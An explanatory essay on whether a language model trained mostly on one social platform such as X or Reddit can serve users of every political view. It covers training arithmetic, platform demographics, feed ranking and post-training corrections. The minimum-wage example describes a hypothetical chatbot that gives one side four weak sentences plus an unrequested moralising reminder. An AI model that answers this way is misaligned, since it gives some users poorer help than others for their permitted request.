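# Can an AI model trained on one social platform serve people of all political views?

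## What training on one platform means, and what serving everyone would require

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on these models, and people ask them about many subjects, including taxes, abortion and immigration. Models learn from text that people wrote, so some critics worry that a model trained mainly on one social platform would reflect the politics of the people who post there and serve people with other views poorly. Others reply that later training can correct such a slant (a consistent lean toward one political side), that the open web has its own slant, or that no model could be neutral whatever it learned from.

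A one-platform model is a language model trained mostly on text from a single social platform, such as X (formerly Twitter), Reddit or Facebook. Small, specialised ones exist. For example, *BERTweet* (2020) describes a model that learned from 850 million English tweets and can fill in missing words but cannot hold a conversation. No leading chatbot is known to be a one-platform model, so the evidence comes from small experiments and partial cases, above all Grok, a chatbot whose owner, SpaceX, also owns X.

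### From raw text to an answer

A chatbot gets its behaviour in four steps, and a platform can enter at any of them.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest. The model works through a huge collection of text and learns to predict the next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one (in English, four tokens make about three words). Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, write the probability of a text x, made of the tokens s₁ to sₙ, as a product:

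p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the chance of one token given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that real text gets a higher probability. If every token counts equally, a platform that supplies a share w of the tokens also supplies a share w of the error that training tries to reduce:

total error = w × (error on the platform's text) + (1 − w) × (error on everything else)

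In a one-platform model w is above one half.

This stage produces a base model, which has no settled opinions and continues whatever text it gets. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) called GPT-2 "chameleon-like" because its output takes on the style and content of the opening it receives. A base model will probably continue an angry partisan post in the same tone, but it will continue a tax textbook in the style of a textbook. So a large w makes the model very familiar with how people talk on a platform, but does not by itself make the finished chatbot answer that way.

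Much of how a model answers comes from the second step, post-training. Developers show the base model examples of good answers and have people or other models rate its attempts. Often they also train a reward model to score answers as people would, and use its scores to guide the rest of the training. Social platforms can supply data for this step too. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that developers can collect human preferences from Reddit votes by treating the comment with more votes as the better answer. *PanGu-Bot* (2022) describes a Chinese chatbot made by further training an existing language model on dialogues, millions of them from the platforms Weibo and Douban. It warns that social media conversations can be noisy, biased and even unsafe.

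The system prompt comes next. It contains the standing instructions that the operator gives a chatbot before the user's first message, and it doesn't change the model itself. An operator could tell a chatbot to check a certain platform before answering questions about the news, or to treat posts there with suspicion, and either instruction would take effect immediately for every user.

The last step is retrieval, in which the chatbot searches the web or a platform while the user waits, then uses what it finds. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock market listing, says that Grok has real-time access to about 350 million posts a day on X, and that this grounds its answers in "diverse viewpoints". This claim is part of a pitch to investors, and critics dispute how diverse the posts are.

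### Posts, votes and searches

People who say that a chatbot "is trained on Reddit" or "runs on X" may mean any of three things, with very different political consequences. The developer may have trained the model on what the platform's users wrote, or used those users' votes to pick training text from elsewhere. Or the chatbot may search the platform when it answers.

Google's PaLM, a large model from 2022, is the best-known case of heavy training on social media posts. Google reported that about half of its training text was social media conversations, and the rest was web pages, books, computer code, Wikipedia and news. PaLM does not clearly qualify as a one-platform model, because half is not a majority and Google gave the share for social media as a whole, not for each platform.

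Smaller experiments have further trained existing models on posts from particular communities. In *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, Wald and Pfahler (2023) did this with six copies of GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). They trained each copy on a different set of between 1.4 and 2.8 million examples. Four sets came from Reddit, one from a Christian forum and one from a Muslim forum. The copies then differed in how they wrote about various social groups. But GPT-Neo had already been trained on a large and varied collection of text, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of adding a community's posts late in training than about a model trained only on those posts.

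GPT-2 was trained on web pages selected using Reddit votes. Radford and colleagues wanted better text than a raw crawl of the web provides, but checking pages by hand would have cost too much. Instead, they collected pages linked from Reddit posts and kept those whose post had at least 3 karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). The resulting dataset, WebText, began as 45 million links. After removing duplicates, Wikipedia pages and anything linked after December 2017, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

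The text in WebText came from the sites that Reddit's users linked to, including newspapers, blogs and reference pages. It is often misdescribed, as in *Datasets for Large Language Models*, which presents it as social media text from Reddit. If Reddit's users leaned one way, the lean would have reached GPT-2 mainly through the outlets they liked to share, and much less through the way they argue with each other. A link needed only three karma to be included, so a small forum of libertarians or socialists could get its favourite links in without any help from the majority. Who was on Reddit to post links probably shaped the collection more than which side won the votes.

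Searching posts doesn't change the model. If the operator switches search off, its influence stops the same day, whereas the effect of training on posts can only be countered with more training. But searching can strongly affect an individual answer. In the first hour after a shooting or an election call, posts may be most of what there is to find, and a chatbot would then be summarising one platform's reaction, however broad its training data.

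PaLM and WebText are old, and outsiders can seldom do the same analysis for current models because laboratories rarely publish how much of the training text came from each source. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 language model releases against a fixed list of disclosure criteria. Only three releases met the criterion for stating which domains the training text came from. None of the three was among the 27 "open-weight" releases, whose makers let anyone download the finished model but share little of how they built it. Meta listed named sources and the proportion of each for its first Llama model, but published nothing equivalent for its successors. When Thinking Machines Lab released its model Inkling in July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Inkling* (2026) that he found "almost nothing of interest" in the training-data document.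 One exception is the *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (2024), which gives a full recipe. The question-and-answer site StackExchange made up 2.3% of the text and the forum Hacker News 0.2%. Those shares are tiny beside PaLM's half, though one small model is weak evidence of what the largest laboratories do.

### How far one platform's posts would go

Without published shares, arithmetic can at least show what is possible. X makes a good test because a current figure for its volume exists, and because SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) puts that model's text at more than 10 trillion tokens, naming X posts as one source among several without a share. The yearly supply of text from a platform is:

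tokens per year = posts per day × fraction that is new text × tokens per post × 365

The first term is SpaceX's figure of 350 million. The second is uncertain because reposts add no new words, and Social Media Today (2026) noted that the filing leaves the split between originals, replies and reposts unclear. Social Media Today (2023) reported X's own breakdown of its 500 million daily posts that year as 100 million originals, 100 million replies, and 300 million quotes and reposts. By that count, 40% of posts were new text, ignoring the comments people add when they quote. Pew Research Center found that 35% of American adults' tweets in 2022–23 were plain retweets, so about 65% contained something new.

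The average number of tokens per post is also uncertain. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) uses Twitter's own average of 33 characters per tweet, which is about six words or eight tokens. *BERTweet* reports an average of 25 tokens, but its dataset excludes retweets and tweets shorter than ten words, so 25 is too high for posts in general. The results below are illustrations based on these figures.

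| Assumption | New tokens per year | One year's share of a 10-trillion-token collection | Years of posts needed to fill half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% new text, 8 tokens a post | 0.4 trillion | 4% | 12 |
| 40% new text, 25 tokens a post | 1.3 trillion | 13% | 4 |
| All new text, 8 tokens a post | 1.0 trillion | 10% | 5 |
| All new text, 25 tokens a post | 3.2 trillion | 32% | under 2 |

The last row is an upper limit that X surely does not reach. On more believable assumptions, a developer who wanted X to supply most of a 10-trillion-token collection would need many years of the archive, including spam and one-word replies. Educating Silicon estimates that ten years of Twitter contain 11 trillion tokens, after removing the quarter of tweets it attributes to bots, and that only a fraction of this text would be of high quality. The estimate still includes reposts. If the 2023 split between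 new text and reposts held throughout the decade, the new text would come to little more than 4 trillion tokens. Developers can give posts more weight by training on them several times, but they would be repeating text when a great deal of fresh text is available. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) estimates that there are 130 trillion tokens in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, and 510 trillion on the indexed web.

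A bigger platform could supply enough text. Educating Silicon roughly estimates that Facebook posts contain 140 trillion tokens, several times the size of any known training collection, but Meta reportedly chose not to use any user data for its Llama 3 model. Access is also limited. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, which include much of social media, and Educating Silicon notes that it has no Twitter data. The companies in a position to build a large one-platform model are therefore the platforms' owners and whoever buys the text from them.

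A platform that supplies a small share of a model's training text can still supply a large share of the political text. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 4% of the training text comes from X, and that politics makes up 10% of the text from X but only 1% of the rest, much of which is code, science and shopping pages. Political text from X is then 0.4% of the total and political text from elsewhere is 0.96%, so X supplies about 29% of the political text. A model trained mostly on other sources can therefore be fairly close to a one-platform model on current affairs.

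### Three readings of "serving everyone"

"Serving people of all political views" can also mean several things. It can mean that the chatbot has no slant by default, so its answers do not consistently lean to one side when users reveal nothing about themselves. It can mean that the chatbot helps users equally well whoever they are, or that it is even-handed, answering requests from opposite sides equally well and equally willingly. Or it can mean that people on each side find their own view stated fairly, in terms they would accept as theirs.

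Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the government should raise the minimum wage. It replies that economists disagree, that much depends on how one weighs higher pay against possible job losses, and that it will not pick a side. If it handles other questions the same way, it passes under the first reading. Then a trade unionist asks it for a speech in favour of a rise and gets two lively pages with figures and a story about a night cleaner. A café owner asks for a speech against and gets four weak sentences, plus a reminder that low-paid families are struggling. The chatbot fails under the second reading, but someone who tested it only with the original question would not have noticed.

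A different chatbot answers the bare question with "Yes, it should" and leans the same way on most other economic questions, so it fails the first reading. It passes the second because it writes both speeches with equal skill and without complaint, and the café owner may be happy with it. But when asked to summarise why people oppose a rise, it replies that employers want to protect their profits. That is true of some employers, but many opponents would say they fear for teenagers and unskilled workers who might never get a first job. The chatbot fails the third reading because these opponents would not recognise themselves in its summary.

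How worrying a one-platform model looks depends on what serving everyone means. If it concerns the default answer to a bare question, post-training and the system prompt can address that directly, whatever text the base model was trained on. If it means stating each side's view fairly, more depends on whether the training text contained that view in its holders' own words. On a platform where opponents of a minimum wage rise appear mostly in screenshots posted for others to mock, a model would see the mockery far more often than the argument. It could still learn to restate the position well, since it may need only a modest number of good examples, and a minority that writes at length could provide them.

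Each reading also requires a different way of judging the chatbot. To say that a model has no slant, one has to say where the middle is, and the middle of American politics is not the middle of Swedish or Indian politics. A test that forces the model to name the candidate it prefers is relevant only to this reading. Judging even-handedness requires only pairs of matching requests, although somebody has to decide what counts as a match. The third reading requires neither a midpoint nor matching requests. It is the best of the three for views outside the main parties, because one can ask a monarchist or a Green whether the chatbot has described their position properly. The chatbot does not have to agree with the position or repeat a false claim as true.

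## The case that a model takes on its platform's politics

Critics of one-platform models rely on three premises and draw a conclusion from them:

1. A language model learns the distribution of its training text, including how often that text takes each side of a political question.
2. The posts on a single platform do not represent the politics of the public.
3. Post-training and the other later steps do not fully undo the lean that this produces.
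4. Therefore the finished model favours some users' politics over other users' politics.

The usual reply to the critics is that post-training can correct a slant, which would make the third premise false. The size of the slant depends on how closely the model's output reflects the politics of its training text, and on how much the platform's posts differ from public opinion.

### From 70% of the posts to every answer

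Take the minimum wage again. Suppose that 70% of the relevant posts in the training text favour a rise (side A) and 30% oppose one (side B). During pretraining the model has to assign probabilities to what comes next in each post. Its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the author actually wrote. If it gives side A the probability q, then:

average error = −0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

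At q = 0.5 the average error is 0.69, and at q = 0.9 it is 0.76. The lowest value, 0.61, comes at q = 0.7, where the slope of the curve, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero. The best-fitting model therefore gives A a probability of exactly 0.7. A model that treated the two sides as equally likely would be worse at predicting what people on the platform write.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) also describe a base model as approximating the distribution of its training text. They argue that its probabilities should be well calibrated when pretraining ends, meaning that continuations it rates at 70% turn up about 70% of the time. The match is only approximate in real models because an exact one would take an impractically large amount of text.

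The answer a user sees depends on how the program chooses from these probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains one method, greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. A chatbot that always gives its most likely answer this way says A every time, so its answers never express the view of the 30% who oppose a rise. If the program instead draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, about three users in ten get B.

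The randomness most chatbots use may not give the minority its share of answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, then called it 200 times. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it moved to B but still did not produce the mixture. Yet when they asked it to describe the split in a single reply, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

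Post-training seems to make this worse. Jang and colleagues tested three base models and their post-trained versions on five such targets, and each base model came closer to the requested mixture on average. For OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every stage of training, the mismatch grew with each stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. One exception was the post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, which came within 0.02 of the 70/30 target.

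These tests show that a chatbot can turn a 70/30 split in its instructions into a unanimous answer. They also weaken the assumption that ordinary post-training softens a majority, although none of this post-training was designed to balance politics. Because the split was in the instructions, the tests don't show that a split in the training text affects the answers. Other researchers have tested that by training models on partisan posts.

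The 0.7 also applies only to text that resembles the user's question. For a dry question about wages, a model with varied training data can draw on textbooks, where the balance of views may be quite different. If a model was trained on one platform, its training data contains little about wages except posts.

### Who uses each platform, and who writes the posts

In the first half of 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,511 American adults which platforms they use. The table also includes results from two of Pew's 2025 surveys. Pew's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025) draws on one of them. techyes' *Pew social media landscape 2025* reported the party figures from the other, which covered Bluesky, a Twitter-like rival to X. Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

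| Platform | Republicans who use it | Democrats who use it | Party of its regular news users |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (2026) | 20% | 19% | 56% Republican, 42% Democratic |
| Reddit (2026) | 20% | 32% | 34% Republican, 63% Democratic |
| Truth Social (2026) | 7% | 1% | 87% Republican, 13% Democratic |
| Bluesky (2025) | 1% | 8% | No figure |

Truth Social, which belongs to Donald Trump's media company, and Bluesky are so politically lopsided that a model trained on either would have very little text from the other side's supporters in its training data. Reddit leans Democratic, and its use also varies with education. In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025), about four in ten college graduates used it, compared with 15% of people with no more than a high school diploma.

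X's partisan mix is the least stable of the four. In 2023, 26% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans used it. Two years later, 24% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats did, and in 2026 the parties were level. On these numbers alone, X's users now look like a fair sample of the two parties, though not of the public, since only 18% of adults use it.

But a model learns from posts, and most users write few of them. Pew Research Center (2019) found that the most active 10% of American Twitter users wrote 80% of the tweets from American users, while the median user tweeted twice a month. In 2021 it found that the most active quarter wrote 97%.

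An invented example shows what this concentration can do. Suppose a platform's users split evenly between sides A and B. A tenth of them write 80% of the posts, and this busy tenth divides 70/30 for A. For the users as a whole to be evenly split, the other nine tenths must lean very slightly to B, with about 48% of them for A. If people on both sides of each group post equally often, then:

share of posts for A = 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.48 ≈ 0.66

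Half the users favour A, but about 66% of the posts do. A model that fits these posts well gives A a probability of about 0.66. If it always gives its most likely answer, it answers A every time, even though half the users favour B.

Twitter in 2020 was more extreme than this. Pew Research Center's *Differences in How Democrats and Republicans Behave on Twitter* matched survey answers to the accounts of 3,518 American adults. The busiest 10% wrote 92% of the tweets, and 69% of that group were Democrats and 26% Republicans. The most active 10% of Democrats also wrote about twice as many tweets a month as the most active 10% of Republicans (157 versus 79). In the invented example, if side A's busy users also wrote twice as much as side B's, A's share of all posts would rise from 66% to about 75%.

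Political posts on Twitter, now X, went from leaning Democratic in 2020 to leaning Republican in 2024. In *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, Törnberg (2026) used the American National Election Studies, large national surveys held around presidential elections, and weighted people by how often they said they posted about politics. In 2020, the Democratic lead among posts was about 56 percentage points. By 2024, X's users still leaned slightly Democratic, but its posts had a modest Republican majority. Many Democrats still visited but had mostly stopped posting. The swing of about 73 points implies a Republican lead of 17, or roughly 58 to 42 excluding people who voted for neither party.

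X in 2024 was thus a real case of nearly balanced users and unbalanced posts, though a somewhat milder one than the invented example. The estimate is rough because people reported their own posting in broad categories, which Törnberg converted into approximate counts. It also covers only American citizens, while people all over the world post on X.

The number of posts per user varies greatly between platforms, even on the same political side. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026) compared conservative posts from 2022 on Truth Social and Reddit. Its main Truth Social sample had 476,119 posts by 2,695 users, or about 177 each. A similarly sized sample from r/Conservative, a Reddit community, had 498,720 posts by 65,917 users, or about eight each. The Truth Social sample may over-represent busy accounts. Even so, one collection of conservative text can reflect the habits of 24 times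 as many people as another of about the same size.

Frequent posters also differ from other supporters of their own party. Törnberg found that on both X and Facebook, the people who posted most about politics were those who felt warmest towards their own party and coldest towards the other. In Pew's 2020 study, 60% of Democrats on Twitter called themselves liberal, compared with 43% of those not on it. Republicans on and off Twitter were about equally conservative. Even if a platform had equal numbers of posts from each party, a model trained on it could misrepresent either one.

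### Ranking, moderation and departures

Platform owners influence which posts people see. The best evidence about X comes from a field experiment by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The 4,965 people who finished the study spent about seven weeks on their assigned feed in the summer of 2023.

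A browser extension recorded the posts that some participants would see in the algorithmic and chronological feeds. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed, while posts from political activists were 27% more common.

The algorithmic feed also changed opinions. People who switched to it from the chronological feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also more likely to follow conservative accounts, but their party identification did not change. Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because users keep following the accounts that the algorithm introduced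 them to.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, found a similar result without human participants. In November 2024 they ran 1,120 accounts on X, each controlled by a language model acting as one of 14 invented Americans. The accounts could like posts and follow people but did not write anything. Right-leaning posts were 23% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed. Left-leaning posts showed no significant change overall, but they were 17% less common in the algorithmic feed for the right-leaning characters.

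The two studies used different methods more than a year apart, so their agreement is good evidence that X's feed favoured the right in that period. It is weaker evidence about a model trained on X, because a post that almost nobody saw can count as much in training as one that millions saw. The feed and the posts can also lean in opposite directions. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research showing that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, yet Democrats wrote most of the political posts in 2020.

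Ranking can still affect the text indirectly. People who follow different accounts probably reply to different things, though neither study measured what people wrote. 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026) describes a study of 715 American users, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which found that X's algorithm promotes posts that make people angry, and that replies in particular make such posts more visible. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) reports that the effect was stronger for Democrats. This gives authors who want readers a reason to provoke the other side, and a model would learn from the resulting posts and the arguments in the replies.

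The link between the feed and the model is much stronger if the developer selects training posts by popularity, or if a chatbot searches the platform and reads the top-ranked results. The posts that the feed promotes would then directly shape the model or its answers.

An owner can also change how much political content people see. In January 2018, Facebook began ranking posts from Pages, the accounts of publishers and other organisations, below posts from friends and family. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) found that this change had an immediate, very large and lasting effect on the share of political posts in users' feeds.

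Moderation affects the text more directly, because a post that moderators delete may never reach a training collection. Rules that don't mention a party can still affect one side more. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) cites research by Mosleh and colleagues on how differences in sharing misinformation can lead to politically unequal penalties. It also cites Renault and colleagues, who found that Community Notes, X's system for users to attach corrections to posts, flagged Republicans more often than Democrats. A note leaves the post in place, so only deletions and suspensions would remove text. According to Pew Research Center, X relaxed some of its content rules after Musk bought it. Posts from before and after the change may differ for that reason too.

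Users who disapprove of such changes can leave. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) describes a wave of people moving there from X after the November 2024 election. Nogara, Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues (2025) found in *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* that the platform already leaned left in early 2024, based on the news sites its active users linked to. Such a move makes both platforms less politically mixed.

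However, the archive still holds old posts by users who have left. Törnberg's figures imply that Democratic voters wrote about 78% of Twitter's political posts in 2020 and about 42% in 2024, again ignoring other voters. He also found that posting fell by nearly half between those years, so Democrats would have written about two thirds of the two years' posts combined. A model trained on many years of X could therefore lean towards the Democrats, even though a chatbot that searches X today would mostly find posts by Republicans.

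### Asking for the other side

Defenders of one-platform models have a good answer to the 70/30 example. A model learns more than the overall split, because it also learns who says what. Suppose three quarters of the posts come from people who write in one recognisable style and favour side A 90% of the time. The remaining quarter write in another style and favour A 10% of the time. The total is still 70% for A:

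0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 whoever is writing has an average error of 0.61, as before. A model that recognises the two styles and gives A 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other has an average error of 0.33. Training a model to reduce this error therefore teaches it to tell the two groups apart and continue either one, as well as teaching it the majority's share. When a café owner asks for the case against a higher minimum wage, the request makes the minority's arguments the likely continuation.

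There is evidence that models have this ability. Morosini and colleagues relied on it for their 14 invented Americans. They cite work by Argyle and colleagues in which GPT-3, given people's demographic backgrounds, approximated how such people answer political questions. Tests by Jang and colleagues also support the objection, because GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 split even though it never acted on it. When asked directly how Americans had answered 100 survey questions, it gave estimates about twice as accurate as the totals from 100 imagined respondents.

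The imitation is imperfect, though. Jang and colleagues had models answer survey questions as Democrats and as Republicans, then compared the answers with real survey results. The gap between the parties was in the right direction on 64% of the questions, and on 76% when the researchers varied the wording and the order of the options. These models had also learned from far more than one platform. A model trained only on Twitter in 2020 would have learned to imitate Democrats from users who were unusually liberal and posted unusually often. Someone who asked it for "the Democratic view" could get a fluent answer that many Democrats would not accept as theirs.

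A model can also learn who says what without learning how many people hold each view. In the example with the busy tenth, a chatbot that accurately reported the balance of its training text would say about two thirds of people favour A. The true figure is half among the platform's users and could be anything among the public.

Critics mainly reply that defaults matter, because most users never ask for the other side. A user who doesn't know that a question is disputed may take the first answer as settled instead of asking for the opposing case. As a rough comparison, 76% of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study were using X's default algorithmic feed when they were recruited, although they could have chosen the chronological one. Some no doubt preferred the default, though, and people may be more active with a chatbot, where a follow-up question takes only a few words.

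A chatbot's ability to voice a minority view does little to change what most people read if few users ask for it. The chatbot would have to offer that view unprompted, and pretraining on posts that mostly favor one side does not teach it to do this.

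## The case that later training can correct the slant

Defenders of one-platform models can accept that a base model picks up its platform's politics. They argue that the finished chatbot's politics depend mostly on its post-training, so a model trained on X or Reddit could still serve people who dislike that platform.

Post-training clearly has a large effect on political answers. It is less clear whether post-training makes them more balanced, because it seemed to push early chatbots to the left.

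### Rozado's chatbots and base models

David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, produced the best-known early evidence. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), he gave 24 chatbots 11 political orientation tests, ten times each. Such tests, which include the Political Compass, use a person's reactions to a list of statements to place them on a political map. Most of the tests placed the chatbots left of centre, though the Nolan Test classed most of them as moderates. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left* noted that the left-leaning group included Grok, even though Musk presents himself as an opponent of left-wing ideology.

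Rozado gave the same tests to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, and they scored close to the centre. This could mean that pretraining on web text left the models neutral and post-training made them lean, but Rozado called this part of the results inconclusive. The base models gave invalid responses 42% of the time, compared with 11% for the chatbots. Rozado's own reading of the responses matched that of the program used to interpret them 93% of the time for chatbots, but only 56% of the time for base models. Random answers also score near the centre on these tests, so the base models' scores could reflect either neutrality or incoherent answers.

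He also showed that a developer can shift a model's political slant with a small amount of text. He fine-tuned three copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chatbot model, by training each one further on a selected set of texts. He trained LeftWingGPT on 7.6 million tokens of left-leaning magazines, books and machine-written answers, and RightWingGPT on 6.8 million tokens of the conservative equivalent. For DepolarizingGPT, he used 17.1 million tokens built around the work of a think tank, the Institute for Cultural Evolution, with answers meant to combine both sides' perspectives. On the tests, the first two moved towards their intended sides and DepolarizingGPT ended up nearer the centre.

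RightWingGPT's extra text would make up less than a millionth of a 10-trillion-token collection, so a very small amount of late training can outweigh much more earlier text on this kind of test. However, Rozado started with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had already been trained on a wide range of sources, probably including many conservative and progressive arguments. Text from a single platform might not include many of both.

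### What newer work says about base models

Those models are now several generations old, and later studies have reached different conclusions about base models. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, used four methods instead of one. He compared models' wording with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, classified the models' policy recommendations, measured how warmly the models wrote about 290 public figures, and repeated the orientation tests. Base models again scored near the centre on the tests, but the other three methods found a mild left lean. Every base model was less slanted overall than the least slanted chatbot. Rozado warns that incoherent text may make base models look more neutral than they are.

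*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, by Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), suggests why chatbots might lean further than their base models. The researchers sampled the training data of OLMo 3, which its developers publish for each stage. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining collection and by 6.3 to 1 in the example answers for post-training, although a smaller share of the post-training text was political. OLMo 3's base model already took the same side as the finished chatbot on the policy issues tested, usually less firmly, so post-training mostly strengthened an existing lean.

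Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is a better example for the defenders. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base model and its post-trained version. The base model completed "Medicare for All would" with the claim that it would be a disaster for the American people, and argued for abortion access as a right. The post-trained version described the Medicare proposal neutrally and set out arguments about abortion from several sides. Tam judged its responses balanced on all 84 prompts.

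Tam argues that earlier research may have found a left lean because it used forced-choice tests, which stop a model from giving its usual balanced answer. That could explain much of Rozado's 2024 result, but not his 2025 finding that chatbots also leaned left in freely written text. Even there, though, a request for policy recommendations pushes a model to favour some policies over others.

### Ratings and reward models

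Some of the leftward push may come from reward models. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three open reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote each pair, one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. A chatbot trained to earn high scores from them would probably drift left.

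The MIT team suspected that the slant came from the people who rate answers, according to Communications of the ACM's *Identifying Political Bias in AI*. To take opinion out of the ratings, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They removed the few political items they found in four sets of facts, then trained models of three sizes on each set. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward models still scored left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones. The gap was especially large on climate, energy and labour unions, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes. A simple model of word patterns showed a similar lean on only one of the four sets, so writing style explains little of the result. The team could not identify the cause.

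One possible cause is that a reward model is usually built from a language model and keeps some of what that model learned in pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". The researchers then trained their own reward models from different bases on the same ratings. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed as they added data, but removing most of it took about 100,000 rated pairs. A reward model built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that much training.

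These are broad values rather than left–right positions, so the study does not show that partisan leanings persist in the same way. It still gives developers of one-platform models a reason for care, because a reward model built from the same base model as the chatbot may start with the lean it is meant to correct. Developers could build the reward model from a more broadly trained model, but it would then bring in that model's values.

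### Reweighting and filtering the posts

A developer can also act before post-training, by changing how much each post counts. In the earlier example of a platform with a very busy tenth of users, 66% of posts favoured side A and 34% favoured side B, although the users were evenly split. To give the two sides equal influence, the developer multiplies the error on each B post by a weight v:

v × 0.34 = 0.66, so v = 0.66 / 0.34 ≈ 1.94

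Each B post now counts about 1.9 times. If q is again the probability that the model gives to side A, the total error is proportional to:

−0.66 × ln(q) − 0.66 × ln(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.5, so the best-fitting model gives the two sides equal probability. Filtering gives the same result by deleting A posts at random until 34 remain for every 34 B posts, which removes 32 of every 100 posts on the subject.

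The weight on each B post rises quickly as a platform becomes more lopsided, from 9 when 90% of posts favour A to 99 when 99% do. At a weight of 99, one eccentric B author has as much influence as 99 ordinary A authors, and the model may learn that author's habits as if they were typical of everyone on side B.

Giving some posts more weight in training also cannot supply arguments that nobody on the platform wrote. Suppose side B's posts about the minimum wage all say that an increase would close cafés, and none mentions that a single national rate is hardest on poor regions. Doubling the weight of those posts doubles the influence of the café argument, but the regional argument still has none. The model would state B's conclusion as often as A's but give fewer arguments for it, so a café owner who asked for a speech against the increase would get a thin one that left out the regional argument.

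Someone also has to sort the posts by side, and sorting errors make the weights wrong. Ceron and colleagues combined two language models to sort documents. In a test on news articles, the combination identified 75% of right-leaning articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones. If a collection had equal numbers of each, and no neutral articles were mislabelled, the developer would count 56 right-leaning articles for every 44 left-leaning ones. Correcting this apparent imbalance would give the left extra weight in a collection that was already even.

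Filtering for quality seems to change the political balance of training data only slightly. Ceron and colleagues found 1.77 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in OLMo 3's main pretraining collection, and 1.66 in the more heavily filtered collection that its developers used next. The developers did not design that filter to balance politics, so this is weak evidence about what a political filter could achieve. The researchers leave for future work how much changing the data would change a model's stances.

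### Fine-tuning on balanced answers

Developers can change how the model answers questions by fine-tuning it on replies that set out both sides, instead of reweighting posts. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured how quickly training on example answers changes a model's stances. They trained small Llama and Qwen base models on two popular collections of such answers, asked them 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed.

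One collection, WildChat, contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and about 72% of its relevant answers are neutral. Training one Llama model on it raised the neutral share of the model's answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, within roughly the first tenth of the training. In the other collection, Alpaca, 67% of relevant answers are supportive. Training the same Llama model on Alpaca did not make its answers on immigration more neutral, and it raised the supportive share by 15 points. The makers of both collections mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, so these political effects were accidental.

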